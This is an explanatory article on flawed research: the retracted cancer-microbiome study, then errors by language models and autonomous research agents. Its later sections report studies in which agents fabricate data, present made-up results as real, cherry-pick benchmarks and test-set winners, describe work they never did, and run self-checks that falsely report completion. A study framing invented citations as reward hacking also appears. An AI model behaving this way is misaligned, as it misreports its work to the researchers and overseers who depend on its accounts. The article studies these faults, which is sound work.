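In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported that traces of microbial DNA could reveal what kind of cancer a patient has. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic data from tumours, normal tissue and blood. Their models distinguished 32 of 33 cancer types from all the others, mostly with 95–100% accuracy, and some worked on blood samples alone. The start-up Micronoma built on the work.

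A model can be highly accurate for a rare cancer without detecting any cases. Only 79 of the 18,116 samples came from adrenal cancer, so a model that always answered "not adrenal cancer" would be 99.6% accurate. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, found that after the strictest removal of contamination, only five of the 33 models were significantly more accurate than a model that always gave the more common answer.

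They were also suspicious of the microbes that the models relied on. The best predictor of adrenal cancer was *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp. For bladder cancer it was a bacterium that lives on seaweed, and for prostate cancer a microbe from hot vents on the sea floor. Poore's team had published its data, so the critics could look for the cause. They worked with Steven Salzberg's group at Johns Hopkins University, and *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) traced the results to human DNA misread as microbial and to a faulty adjustment of the counts.

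### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Sequencing machines produce millions of short DNA sequences called reads. Poore's team discarded the reads that matched the human genome and compared the rest with a database of 59,974 microbial genomes. The analysis went wrong in three steps.

1. The first filter was incomplete. In the three cancer types that Gihawi and colleagues rechecked, it left an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample.
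2. Many genomes in the database were unfinished drafts, and some contained stretches of human DNA under a bacterial name.
3. The database did not include the human genome, so a leftover human read could match only a microbe.

Poore's team counted 327,985 reads from *Streptococcus* in one bladder tumour. Gihawi and colleagues found only one such read when they used a database that contained the human genome and only complete bacterial genomes. Ge, Lu and colleagues later compared 4,550 samples in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (2024) and found that half of the original counts were at least 56 times too high.

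The original team defended its work in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They found human contamination in only about 1% of the database's genomes, and objected that the critics' filter used a human genome released after the 2020 paper. But 1% is about 600 genomes, and even a few could cause large errors. Ge and colleagues explain that the contamination usually consists of sequences repeated many times in the human genome, so one such sequence in a bacterial genome can match hundreds of thousands of human reads. The team could also have included an earlier human genome in its database. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* that the standard database for the same matching program includes a human genome.

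The method did get some known answers right, such as finding high levels of human papillomavirus in cervical cancers, which the virus causes. These results show that the method can detect a microbe that is present, but they don't rule out false positives. Running pure human DNA through the method would have tested for those.

### How zeros became a signal

Sequencing centres use different equipment, so Poore's team adjusted the counts before training the models. The adjustment began with voom, a method designed for measuring gene activity in a single organism, where most genes have counts above zero. Voom takes logarithms, and because zero has no logarithm, it first adds a half to each count. *voomDDA* gives the formula:

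log₂((count + 0.5) / (total reads + 1) × 1,000,000)

A count of zero becomes about −1 in a sample with one million reads and about −3 in a sample with four million. The values differ even though the microbe is absent from both samples. If samples of one cancer tend to have more reads than samples of another, the converted zeros will help tell the two cancers apart.

Next, the team corrected for differences between sequencing centres. Suppose one centre's values seem 0.5 too high, so the correction lowers them all by 0.5, including the converted zeros. Any cancer type sequenced only at this centre then has lower converted zeros than the others. Zhu and colleagues report that ten cancer types, including adrenal cancer, came only from the University of North Carolina. The correction could therefore mark the cancer type in the data even if nobody entered it as an input.

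For example, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no reads from the shrimp virus in the raw data, and the other had two. After the adjustment, 71 of the 79 adrenal cancers had the identical value 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other samples had a value that low. A model can therefore find 90% of the adrenal cancers with one rule and very few false alarms.

Gihawi and colleagues then selected samples and microbes whose raw counts were all zero, replaced the zeros with the adjusted values and trained models on them. The typical model detected 94% of the samples with its target cancer and correctly rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of 32 cancer types, the new model did at least as well as the original.

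### Was it really leakage?

Sepich-Poore and colleagues replied that they had not given the adjustment procedure the cancer types. They also trained models separately on data from each centre, where differences between centres could not matter, and found that models using raw counts predicted cancer type as well as those using adjusted counts. This is good evidence that the adjustment did not create the whole signal. But the raw counts consisted largely of misread human DNA, which may differ between cancers, so the result does not show that the signal came from microbes.

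Austin and Korem (2025), who had both worked on the 2024 defence, made a subtler objection in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*. They simulated 100 samples in two groups, with ten microbes that occurred in only one group and an eleventh that occurred in neither. They applied a common transformation that divides each value by an average of the values in its sample and never uses the group labels. Afterwards, the absent microbe's values separated the two groups perfectly, because they now depended on the other microbes in each sample. The same transformation reproduced three of the four examples in the 2023 critique.

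Austin and Korem are right that a predictive zero does not prove leakage, and this weakens the test on all-zero data. It does not make the 2020 finding sound, and they do not say it does. If the rest of the sample is mostly mislabelled human DNA, a summary of it is not evidence of microbes. Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, called their argument a straw man because the critique had described two major errors. However, the critique had also stated that either error alone would invalidate the study, and only the mislabelled human DNA clearly does.

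*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors, after experts reviewed the criticisms and the defence. Later work has supported the critics. *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer* (Gihawi, Wood and Clark, 2025) examined different data from 8,908 patients with 22 cancer types and found that only colorectal tumours had clearly distinct microbial communities.

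### Studies that reused the data

By then other papers had cited the study 610 times, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024). Many of those papers did not use its data, but at least 14 studies did and were therefore at risk. Gihawi and colleagues named 12 of them, on subjects such as survival in breast cancer and differences between racial groups. Their list omitted *Gene-Microbiome Co-expression Networks in Colon Cancer*, which took its microbial counts from the same dataset, and a mesothelioma study that Pentimalli, Krstic-Demonacos and colleagues later amended in *Correction* (2025).

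Corrections have been slow. One of the 12 teams withdrew its paper in September 2025 after it reanalysed its data with updated methods and could not reproduce its results (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, 2025, *Retraction Note*). Another journal attached a warning to a study of adrenal cancer (*Expression of Concern*, 2024).

The retracted paper's data also seem to have stayed in use. *Microbiome‐Based Colon Cancer Patient Stratification and Survival Analysis* came out in November 2024, five months after the retraction. It took its microbial data from a public cancer portal and a database of 59,974 genomes. Poore's database had exactly the same number of genomes, so the data were probably the same.

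### Have checklists helped?

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a 21-question form on which researchers must argue that their model has no leakage. They found that it would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers, but they had designed the form and already knew about the errors. They acknowledge that researchers can fill it in wrongly and that readers cannot check the answers without the code and data. In 2024 they and 17 other researchers published REFORMS, a broader checklist with 32 recommendations. Medicine has its own reporting guideline for AI prediction models, TRIPOD+AI.

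The early evidence is discouraging. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* compared 214 abstracts on orthopaedic surgery from before the guideline with 308 from the 18 months after it. No abstract in either group met all four requirements examined. The share that gave both the number of patients and the number of outcomes rose from 33% to 40%, which could be due to chance. Researchers had probably begun many of the later studies before the guideline appeared, so 18 months is a short time in which to see an effect.

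Better reporting would not necessarily reduce leakage, and there is little sign that leakage has declined. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a 2026 review of a dangerous tear in the main artery, found that 25 of 40 studies had selected variables or filled in missing values before splitting their data. Some of those studies dated from 2025. Leaky results also enter the summaries that doctors rely on. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) argue in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates* that leaky results inflated a published comparison in which brain scans seemed to predict the success of depression treatment better than ordinary clinical information.

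## Language models as research assistants since 2022

The cancer and civil-war models were each built to answer a single question. Large language models (LLMs), which many researchers have used since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, can help with almost any step of research, including finding and summarising papers, labelling data and writing analysis code. An LLM generates text in small pieces, each a likely continuation of the text so far. A likely continuation can be false, and false answers are usually as fluent as true ones, so many of an LLM's mistakes are silent errors.

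### Invented references

References have a predictable form. The reference to a famous paper appears many times in an LLM's training data, so the LLM can often reproduce it. For an obscure paper, it may combine names, title words and a journal that often appear together. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) examines one such reference, to a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session treatments for mental health. The listed first author had published on that subject, and the listed co-authors had published with the first author. The volume and page numbers were plausible, and the DOI, an article's permanent identifier, began like the journal's real ones.

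Invented references can appear even when researchers start from real papers. In September 2025, *PNAS* published a commentary on the ageing brain. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the commentary's authors gave Microsoft Copilot the PubMed numbers of the papers they wanted to cite and had it produce formatted references. A PubMed number contains no information about a paper's title or authors, so a system that does not look it up can only guess them. Most of the dozen or so published references do not appear in public databases. The journal retracted the commentary in July 2026 because of the references and an AI-generated figure.

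Language models differ widely in how often they invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search, and the share of responses with an invented reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the time, and roughly one in five of its answers contained an invented reference.

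Language models with web search still make many citation errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for full references. The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests that the models still relied heavily on memory. Some references had a single wrong detail, while others had the wrong author, title and journal. When an ordinary program fetched the official record and the model then revised its answer, the share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%.

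### How many reach published papers?

Researchers can catch invented references before they publish, so tests of models don't measure how many end up in the literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. The team searched for each cited title in large databases. Some titles had always failed to match because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only the increase in unmatched titles since ChatGPT appeared.

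By August 2025 this increase had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. If the trend continued to December, these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The estimate assumes that nothing else made titles harder to match after 2022. The rate was higher in papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use, which supports the estimate. Most of the affected papers had a few invented references among many real ones.

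A second audit found far fewer fabricated references. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in healthcare at Columbia University, began it after an AI tool inserted a fabricated source into one of his manuscripts, according to Fortune (2026). Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The Decoder puts the total at 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone.

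Most of this gap probably arises because Topaz's audit, as Practical Neurology notes, left out references without a PubMed identifier. An invented paper will often have none. A third estimate also suggests that Topaz's figures are too low. *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI screened about 4,000 publications from 2025, and journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Naddaf and Quill report that 65 of these cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. That is 1.6% of the sample, about seven times Topaz's rate for the same year, and it is probably an underestimate because nobody checked the other 3,900 by hand. Topaz's audit is still good evidence that invented references became more common, because it applied the same rule throughout.

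Papers at artificial intelligence conferences also contain invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Naddaf and Quill put the share of affected papers at about 0.3% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. Their count includes works that do not exist and works cited with largely wrong author lists, but excludes wrong years and similar errors.

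### Why reviewers miss them

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 invented references in papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. An invented reference can pass a quick look if it has a plausible title, familiar names and a working link. In a small survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 39 of 94 authors said they copied formatted references without checking them.

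Journals do not reliably catch the errors either. Zhao and colleagues compared bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. But Grounded AI's chief executive told *Nature* that its tool flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published papers, so publishers must be stopping a large share. Both can be true because Zhao's team traced only preprints that were later published, and papers with many invented references are presumably more likely to be rejected.

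Checking references by computer is cheap (Russinovich and colleagues did it for about four cents a paper), but the tools raise many false alarms, so people have to confirm the results. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, could confirm only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. ICLR (2026), another large AI conference, reports that its system flagged references to real papers whose foreign-language titles authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore reviewed each flagged submission before the organisers rejected it. The organisers of the 2026 ACL conference checked the final versions of papers they had already accepted, found over 100 with non-existent references, and rejected them all.

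An invented reference in an introduction does not change a measured result, and 91% of the affected papers in Topaz's audit had only one or two. Topaz would correct such papers and retract only those whose conclusions depend on the missing sources, but two former editors of medical journals would retract them all. Invented references do more harm in review articles, where the literature is the evidence, and Topaz's team found a 57% higher rate of them there. References to real papers that do not support the claim may be a bigger problem, because Zhao and colleagues consider them more common than invented ones and no database lookup can detect them.

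### Summaries that are too broad

Suppose a trial finds that 62 of 100 adults slept better after taking a drug, and a summary reports that "the drug improves sleep". The summary omits that 38 people did not benefit and that the trial included only adults. Readers are unlikely to notice such omissions, because a sentence still reads well without its qualifications and people usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the original.

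Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether each summary dropped a number or a limit so that a finding about some people became a claim about a whole group, changed "the treatment worked" to "the treatment works", or turned a finding into a recommendation.

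Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 stated a broad conclusion of one of these kinds, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. The number of such summaries rose to 80 when the prompt explicitly asked the model to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. A researcher who adds such a request as a precaution may therefore put more trust in a less reliable summary.

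Scientists and journalists also exaggerate findings, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with experts who summarise articles for a medical newsletter. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the original articles.

The measure is strict because it counts changes from past to present tense, which are often harmless, and the researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. But the most common change was dropping a quantity, which can matter to a doctor deciding whom to treat. It also matters to anyone writing a literature review from fifty summaries by one model, because the errors are mostly in the same direction and will not cancel out.

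The "temperature" setting controls how random a model's choice of words is. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but people who use an ordinary chat window generally cannot change this setting.

### Labels that erase a real difference

Social scientists often turn texts into data by labelling them. They might mark each of 100,000 online posts as hostile or not, then compare two groups of users. Language models label texts far more cheaply than people do. A careful researcher first checks the model's accuracy on a few hundred posts, but a high score does not guarantee a correct comparison, because the comparison also depends on which posts the model mislabels.

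Suppose 30% of group A's posts and 20% of group B's are hostile. The model flags 90% of the hostile posts in each group. It also wrongly flags 10% of A's harmless posts and 20% of B's, perhaps because B's members use slang that the model misclassifies as hostile.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hostile | 30% | 20% |
| Hostile and found | 0.9 × 30% = 27% | 0.9 × 20% = 18% |
| Harmless but flagged | 0.1 × 70% = 7% | 0.2 × 80% = 16% |
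| Share the model reports | 34% | 34% |
| Labels that are correct | 90% | 82% |

The model's labels give a rate of 34% for both groups, which hides a real gap of ten points. If the groups are the same size, 86% of the labels are correct, a level of accuracy many researchers would accept. Labelling a million more posts would make the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

The same model can also create a false difference. If 25% of the posts in each group were hostile, it would flag 30% of A's posts and 37.5% of B's. If it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless posts in each group, the original gap would shrink only from ten points to eight. The main danger is therefore an error rate that differs between the groups.

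In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets with 18 models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels, for instance if an effect was no longer significant. The conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and for half with small ones. The models' errors hid real effects more often than they produced false ones.

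The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying political ideology. It was highest for results near the usual significance cut-off (p = 0.05), where almost 70% of conclusions were wrong. A tiny change in the labels can move such a result across the cut-off, and labels from a second human team might have done the same. Part of the 31% therefore reflects fragile findings as well as bad labels.

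"LLM hacking" takes its name from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. Baumann and colleagues could use a few models and some rewordings of the prompt to produce a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no real effect. They could also hide 98.1% of the real effects and reverse the direction of 68.3%. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in how often honest researchers would go wrong, and no wording is reliably better than the rest. But each wording gives slightly different labels, so someone who tries several can choose the result they prefer, and a reader who sees only the final prompt cannot tell that they did.

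### Correcting the labels

Researchers can remove the bias if people also label a random sample of the texts. The method, called prediction-powered inference, uses the sample to estimate the model's average error and then adjusts the total:

corrected share = average model label over all texts + average of (human label − model label) over the sample

Each label is 1 for hostile and 0 for harmless. Suppose people label 500 posts from each group, and the samples happen to match the groups exactly. In group A's sample, the model wrongly flagged 35 posts and missed 15. The human label minus the model's label is −1 for each wrongly flagged post, +1 for each missed post, and 0 for the rest. The average difference is −20/500, or −4 percentage points, and adding it to the model's 34% gives the true 30%. In group B's sample, the model wrongly flagged 80 posts and missed 10. The average difference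 is −70/500, or −14 points, and adding it to 34% gives 20%.

The method assumes that the sample is random and that the human labels are correct. If people label only the clear-cut posts, they will find a lower error rate than the model has on the full dataset, and the correction will be too small. In this example the researcher must also correct each group separately. Pooling the two samples would give an average correction of −9 points, so both groups would come out at 25% and the gap between them would still be hidden.

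Real samples vary by chance, which limits how much the model can improve the estimate. In group B, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, the same as from the 500 human labels alone. In group A, where the model is more accurate, the correction reduces the standard error from 2.0 to 1.4 points. Unless the model is very accurate, its labels therefore add much less precision than the same number of human labels would.

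Baumann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from real data. With just 100 human labels and no model, about 10% of tests produced a false positive, meaning they showed an effect that did not exist. When researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction, 30–40% did. Two statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended level, but with them researchers would miss up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects. If a false discovery would be harmful, a small sample labelled by people may be the better choice.

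Few researchers reach the stage of choosing a correction for labelling errors. Baumann's team reviewed 93 papers on labelling with LLMs. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least in some conditions, but more than half of those 85 did not discuss checking the model's labels.

### Code that runs but gives the wrong answer

A request written in ordinary language leaves many choices about the analysis open, such as which table to use, which rows to include and which statistical test to run. A program based on the wrong choice can still run without errors. For example, a researcher might ask for the unemployment rate among young women and get a program that also includes men, which would still produce a believable percentage.

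*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) measured how often programs written by AI models ran but gave wrong answers, using data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. In the basic set-up, 46 of the 71 programs that ran (64.8%) gave a wrong answer, mostly because they selected the wrong rows. This mistake almost disappeared in the other set-ups, apparently because the models then had descriptions of the data. In the best set-up, 18 of the 87 programs that ran (20.7%) were still wrong, often because they used the wrong unit or returned a table of the wrong shape.

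Letting the model try again after a crash did not solve the problem. Second attempts were exactly right about as often when the model was given the error message (14 of 20) as when it started over without it (10 of 15). A program that runs with the wrong unit produces no error message, so nothing prompts a second attempt.

*Grading the Grader* (2026) describes a case where fixing a crash left a statistical mistake in place. The task was to test whether a better kind of blade passes inspection 3% more often than the standard kind. The model's first program calculated a p-value of 0.006, then crashed on a later line. An automatic inspector reported the crash, and the model rewrote the program with the same faulty statistics. The new version ran, the inspector approved it, and the model confidently cited 0.006 in its written answer. The program had counted only one tail of the probability distribution,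 and counting both would double the p-value to 0.012. That is still below 0.05, so the mistake probably didn't change this conclusion. It would have if the program had calculated 0.03, because the correct value would then have been 0.06.

Silent errors also made up most of the failures studied in a more elaborate system. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 failed runs of a data-analysis system that repeatedly checks its own work. In 405 of them (69.8%), the system delivered a wrong result that looked normal, and its checks produced no warning. This percentage is a share of failed runs, not all runs, so it does not measure how often the system fails.

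Missing checks in the code are a common cause of errors. Mo cites a study in which 35% of LLM-written code was less robust than human code, and over 90% of the weaknesses came from missing conditional checks. For instance, a program that joins two tables might not test whether the join has duplicated some patients' records.

Reading AI-written code is a poor way to find its errors. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) lists the errors in code that AI wrote for a mathematics project. All of them were found by comparing the output with a known value, and none by reading the code. One faulty limit corrupted a sequence only after about the 104th term, so tests on small cases all passed. Another program used rounded decimals where it needed exact arithmetic, so its output looked like proof that a solvable problem had no solution, and a researcher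 who believed it would have given up on the problem.

### What newer models have improved

Language models have become less likely to invent references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites earlier tests in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. But the number of invented references in published papers was still rising in early 2026, presumably because far more researchers now use the models. For example, if the error rate falls by two thirds while use grows tenfold, the number of errors more than triples.

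Better models may still invent references. Models are usually thought to do this when they do not know a real source, in which case more knowledge and better search should help. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tests whether training encourages it instead. Developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and people may prefer answers that look well supported. Inventing a source would then be reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. To separate the two explanations, the researchers compare versions of the same model from successive stages of training and ask questions that have no correct source, so that any reference must be invented. If training does encourage invention, making models larger will not be enough to stop it.

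In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, which ended in March 2025, newer models in several families were more likely than older ones to state broad conclusions in their summaries. For GPT-4 Turbo, the odds of a broad conclusion were 2.6 times those for the original abstracts, and for the later ChatGPT-4o they were 9 times. For Meta's LLaMA models, they rose from 2.6 times in version 2 to 39 times in version 3.3. But the figure for ChatGPT-4.5 was about 2.4 times, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the originals, so the fault is avoidable.

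Labelling improves slowly as models get larger. Baumann and colleagues found that a model's accuracy at a task explained only 8% of the variation in risk, while the nature of the task explained 21%. Even an accurate model can make more mistakes on one group than on another, as with the hostile posts.

Analysis code has probably improved the most. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested models that run on a researcher's own computer by having them prepare data from a long-running survey. The data prepared by the best model, Gemma 4 31B, produced six regression results, all identical to those from the correct data. The worst, Ministral 3 14B, wrote programs that ran without warnings and produced data that looked plausible but contained errors. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data exposed the errors, and a researcher preparing a new dataset has no correct version to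 compare it with.

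## AI agents that run whole studies since 2024

A researcher who asks a language model for a program can look at the output before using it, but an AI agent that runs a whole study uses the output itself and goes on to the next step. In 2024, the company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, one of the first systems to cover the entire research pipeline. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) reports that a later system, FARS, wrote 100 papers in 228 hours in February 2026, without human help and at an average cost of $1,040 each.

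### From idea to manuscript

A person usually starts the agent with a research question and sometimes a dataset. The agent's language model then repeatedly writes down what to do next, runs a command and reads the result. The agent uses this loop to search the literature, pick a hypothesis, write and repair code, run experiments, analyse the results and write a paper. Some systems also have a language model review the draft. The AI Scientist v2, from 2025, explores many versions of an experiment, and a language model picks the one to develop further.

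Few people could follow every step these agents take. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 135 papers, each taking about 14 hours of running time. The agent using Kimi K3 recorded a median of 4,409 steps per paper. At ten seconds a step, a person would need about 12 hours to read a record of that length.

Many developers do not publish what others would need to reproduce a run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the necessary execution records or random seeds (the starting values for random choices). Readers therefore often see only the finished paper.

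### Four faults in two early systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for four faults: poor choice of benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics and selection after the fact. Both systems ran on language models that are now well out of date. To make sure the task was not in the models' training data, the researchers invented a puzzle in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

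A benchmark is a standard dataset for comparing methods, and a researcher can make a method look good by choosing easy ones. Luo and colleagues asked each system to choose four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, listed under random names and in random order. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across difficulty levels, but when the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, up from 18%.

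To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had used the test labels. Neither system used them. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another, apparently because it had replaced the supplied data with a small sample or with data it had generated. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs. The finished papers did not always mention these substitutions.

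The test for misuse of metrics gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy, with the labels altered so that one looked worse. Neither system systematically chose the more favourable measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the prompt listed first. When the shape-based measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was less favourable.

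Both systems failed the test for selection after the fact. Each runs several experiments, and a language model then picks which to pursue or report. That model could see the test-set scores, which are a fair measure only if they aren't used to make the choice. Suppose 20 useless methods each guess the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. Each should score about 50%, but the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, and a paper that reports only that one will make a useless method look better than chance.

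Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked the same on training, validation and test data, then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A model that ignored test scores would have kept making the same choices. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the best training and validation results in 32% of trials, down from 82%, and the one with the worst in 49%, up from zero. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but by less.

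### What an auditor can detect

With selection after the fact, all the code can be correct and every number in the paper can be real, because the fault lies in the experiments that the paper leaves out. Luo and colleagues therefore measured how much an auditor gains from seeing the logs and code. For each type of fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and inserted some of the faults by hand. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, whether the fault was present.

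| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts from paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The paper alone was almost useless, since guessing would give 50%. Logs and code helped a lot, but the auditor still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects while catching 78% of the faulty ones. If one project in ten had the fault, 1,000 audits would produce 78 correct flags and 270 false ones. A newer model would presumably read the logs better, but it could do little more with the paper alone, because the evidence is usually not in it.

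### Made-up data

An agent that cannot get an experiment to work may invent the results. *MLR-Bench* (2025) tested agents on 201 open-ended machine-learning research topics from academic workshops. According to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), it found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases it inspected. Yang and colleagues describe a common pattern in which an experiment fails, the agent generates placeholder data so that the program can run, and the paper then presents the output as a real result.

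The models in *MLR-Bench* are old, but Yang and colleagues found the same behaviour in seven models from around the start of 2026. They wrote 33 tasks that nobody could complete honestly, so the only correct response was to stop and explain why. In one task, the model had to write a maintenance plan based on a file of sensor readings, but the file contained nine column headings and no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C and drew up a schedule for four machines that did not exist. It had the fewest cases of misconduct of the seven models, with one in 33 tasks, compared with two for GPT-5.2 and twelve for Kimi 2.5 Pro.

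The overall "problem rate" was 34.2% (79 of 231 runs). Human annotators found outright misconduct in 36 of those runs (15.6% of all runs) and poor methods without misconduct in the other 43. Neither percentage measures how often agents fabricate results in ordinary studies, where an honest answer is usually possible.

Much of the concealment came from instructions that pushed the models to complete the task. When Yang and colleagues removed those instructions, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models made up data just as often, but they usually disclosed it. This is a large improvement for a human reader, who can ignore the made-up result, but it helps less if another program reads only the data file.

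None of the models peeked at test data or reported only the favourable metrics, which agrees with what Luo and colleagues found in older systems. Yang and colleagues suggest that models have learned the explicit rules of data science but have not learned that a study should stop when it has no data.

### Papers that do not match the work

Lee and colleagues tested newer models on problems that might have honest solutions. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. They specified what a good follow-up would have to show. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and no time limit. An AI judge then checked each submission's integrity and completeness, and whether it met the scientist's standard.

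Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the integrity check:

| Model | Papers that passed, out of 15 | Share of individual integrity criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

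A paper failed the check if it broke even one criterion. If 90% had been enough, 31 papers would have passed, all of them from the top three models. The most common problems were papers that did not match their code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the agent's own records (85) and descriptions of work the agent had never done (68). Only two papers contained results the agent had typed into the code and presented as computed.

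GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and also came first. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another company's model regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, so the figure of 21 depends heavily on the judge. Both models ranked OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's and the open-weight ones in the same order. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked some of the unsupported numbers by hand and found that most were real results attached to the wrong experiment.

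Lee and colleagues restarted the agents up to five times to review their own work, so the agents had several chances to find these mistakes. The researchers read the records of 64 runs, and in 58 of them the agent had accepted weak evidence that its work was correct or complete. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods in two settings, but its program for launching the experiments left out one setting. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had run, but this program took its list of experiments from the first. The check therefore reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments were missing.

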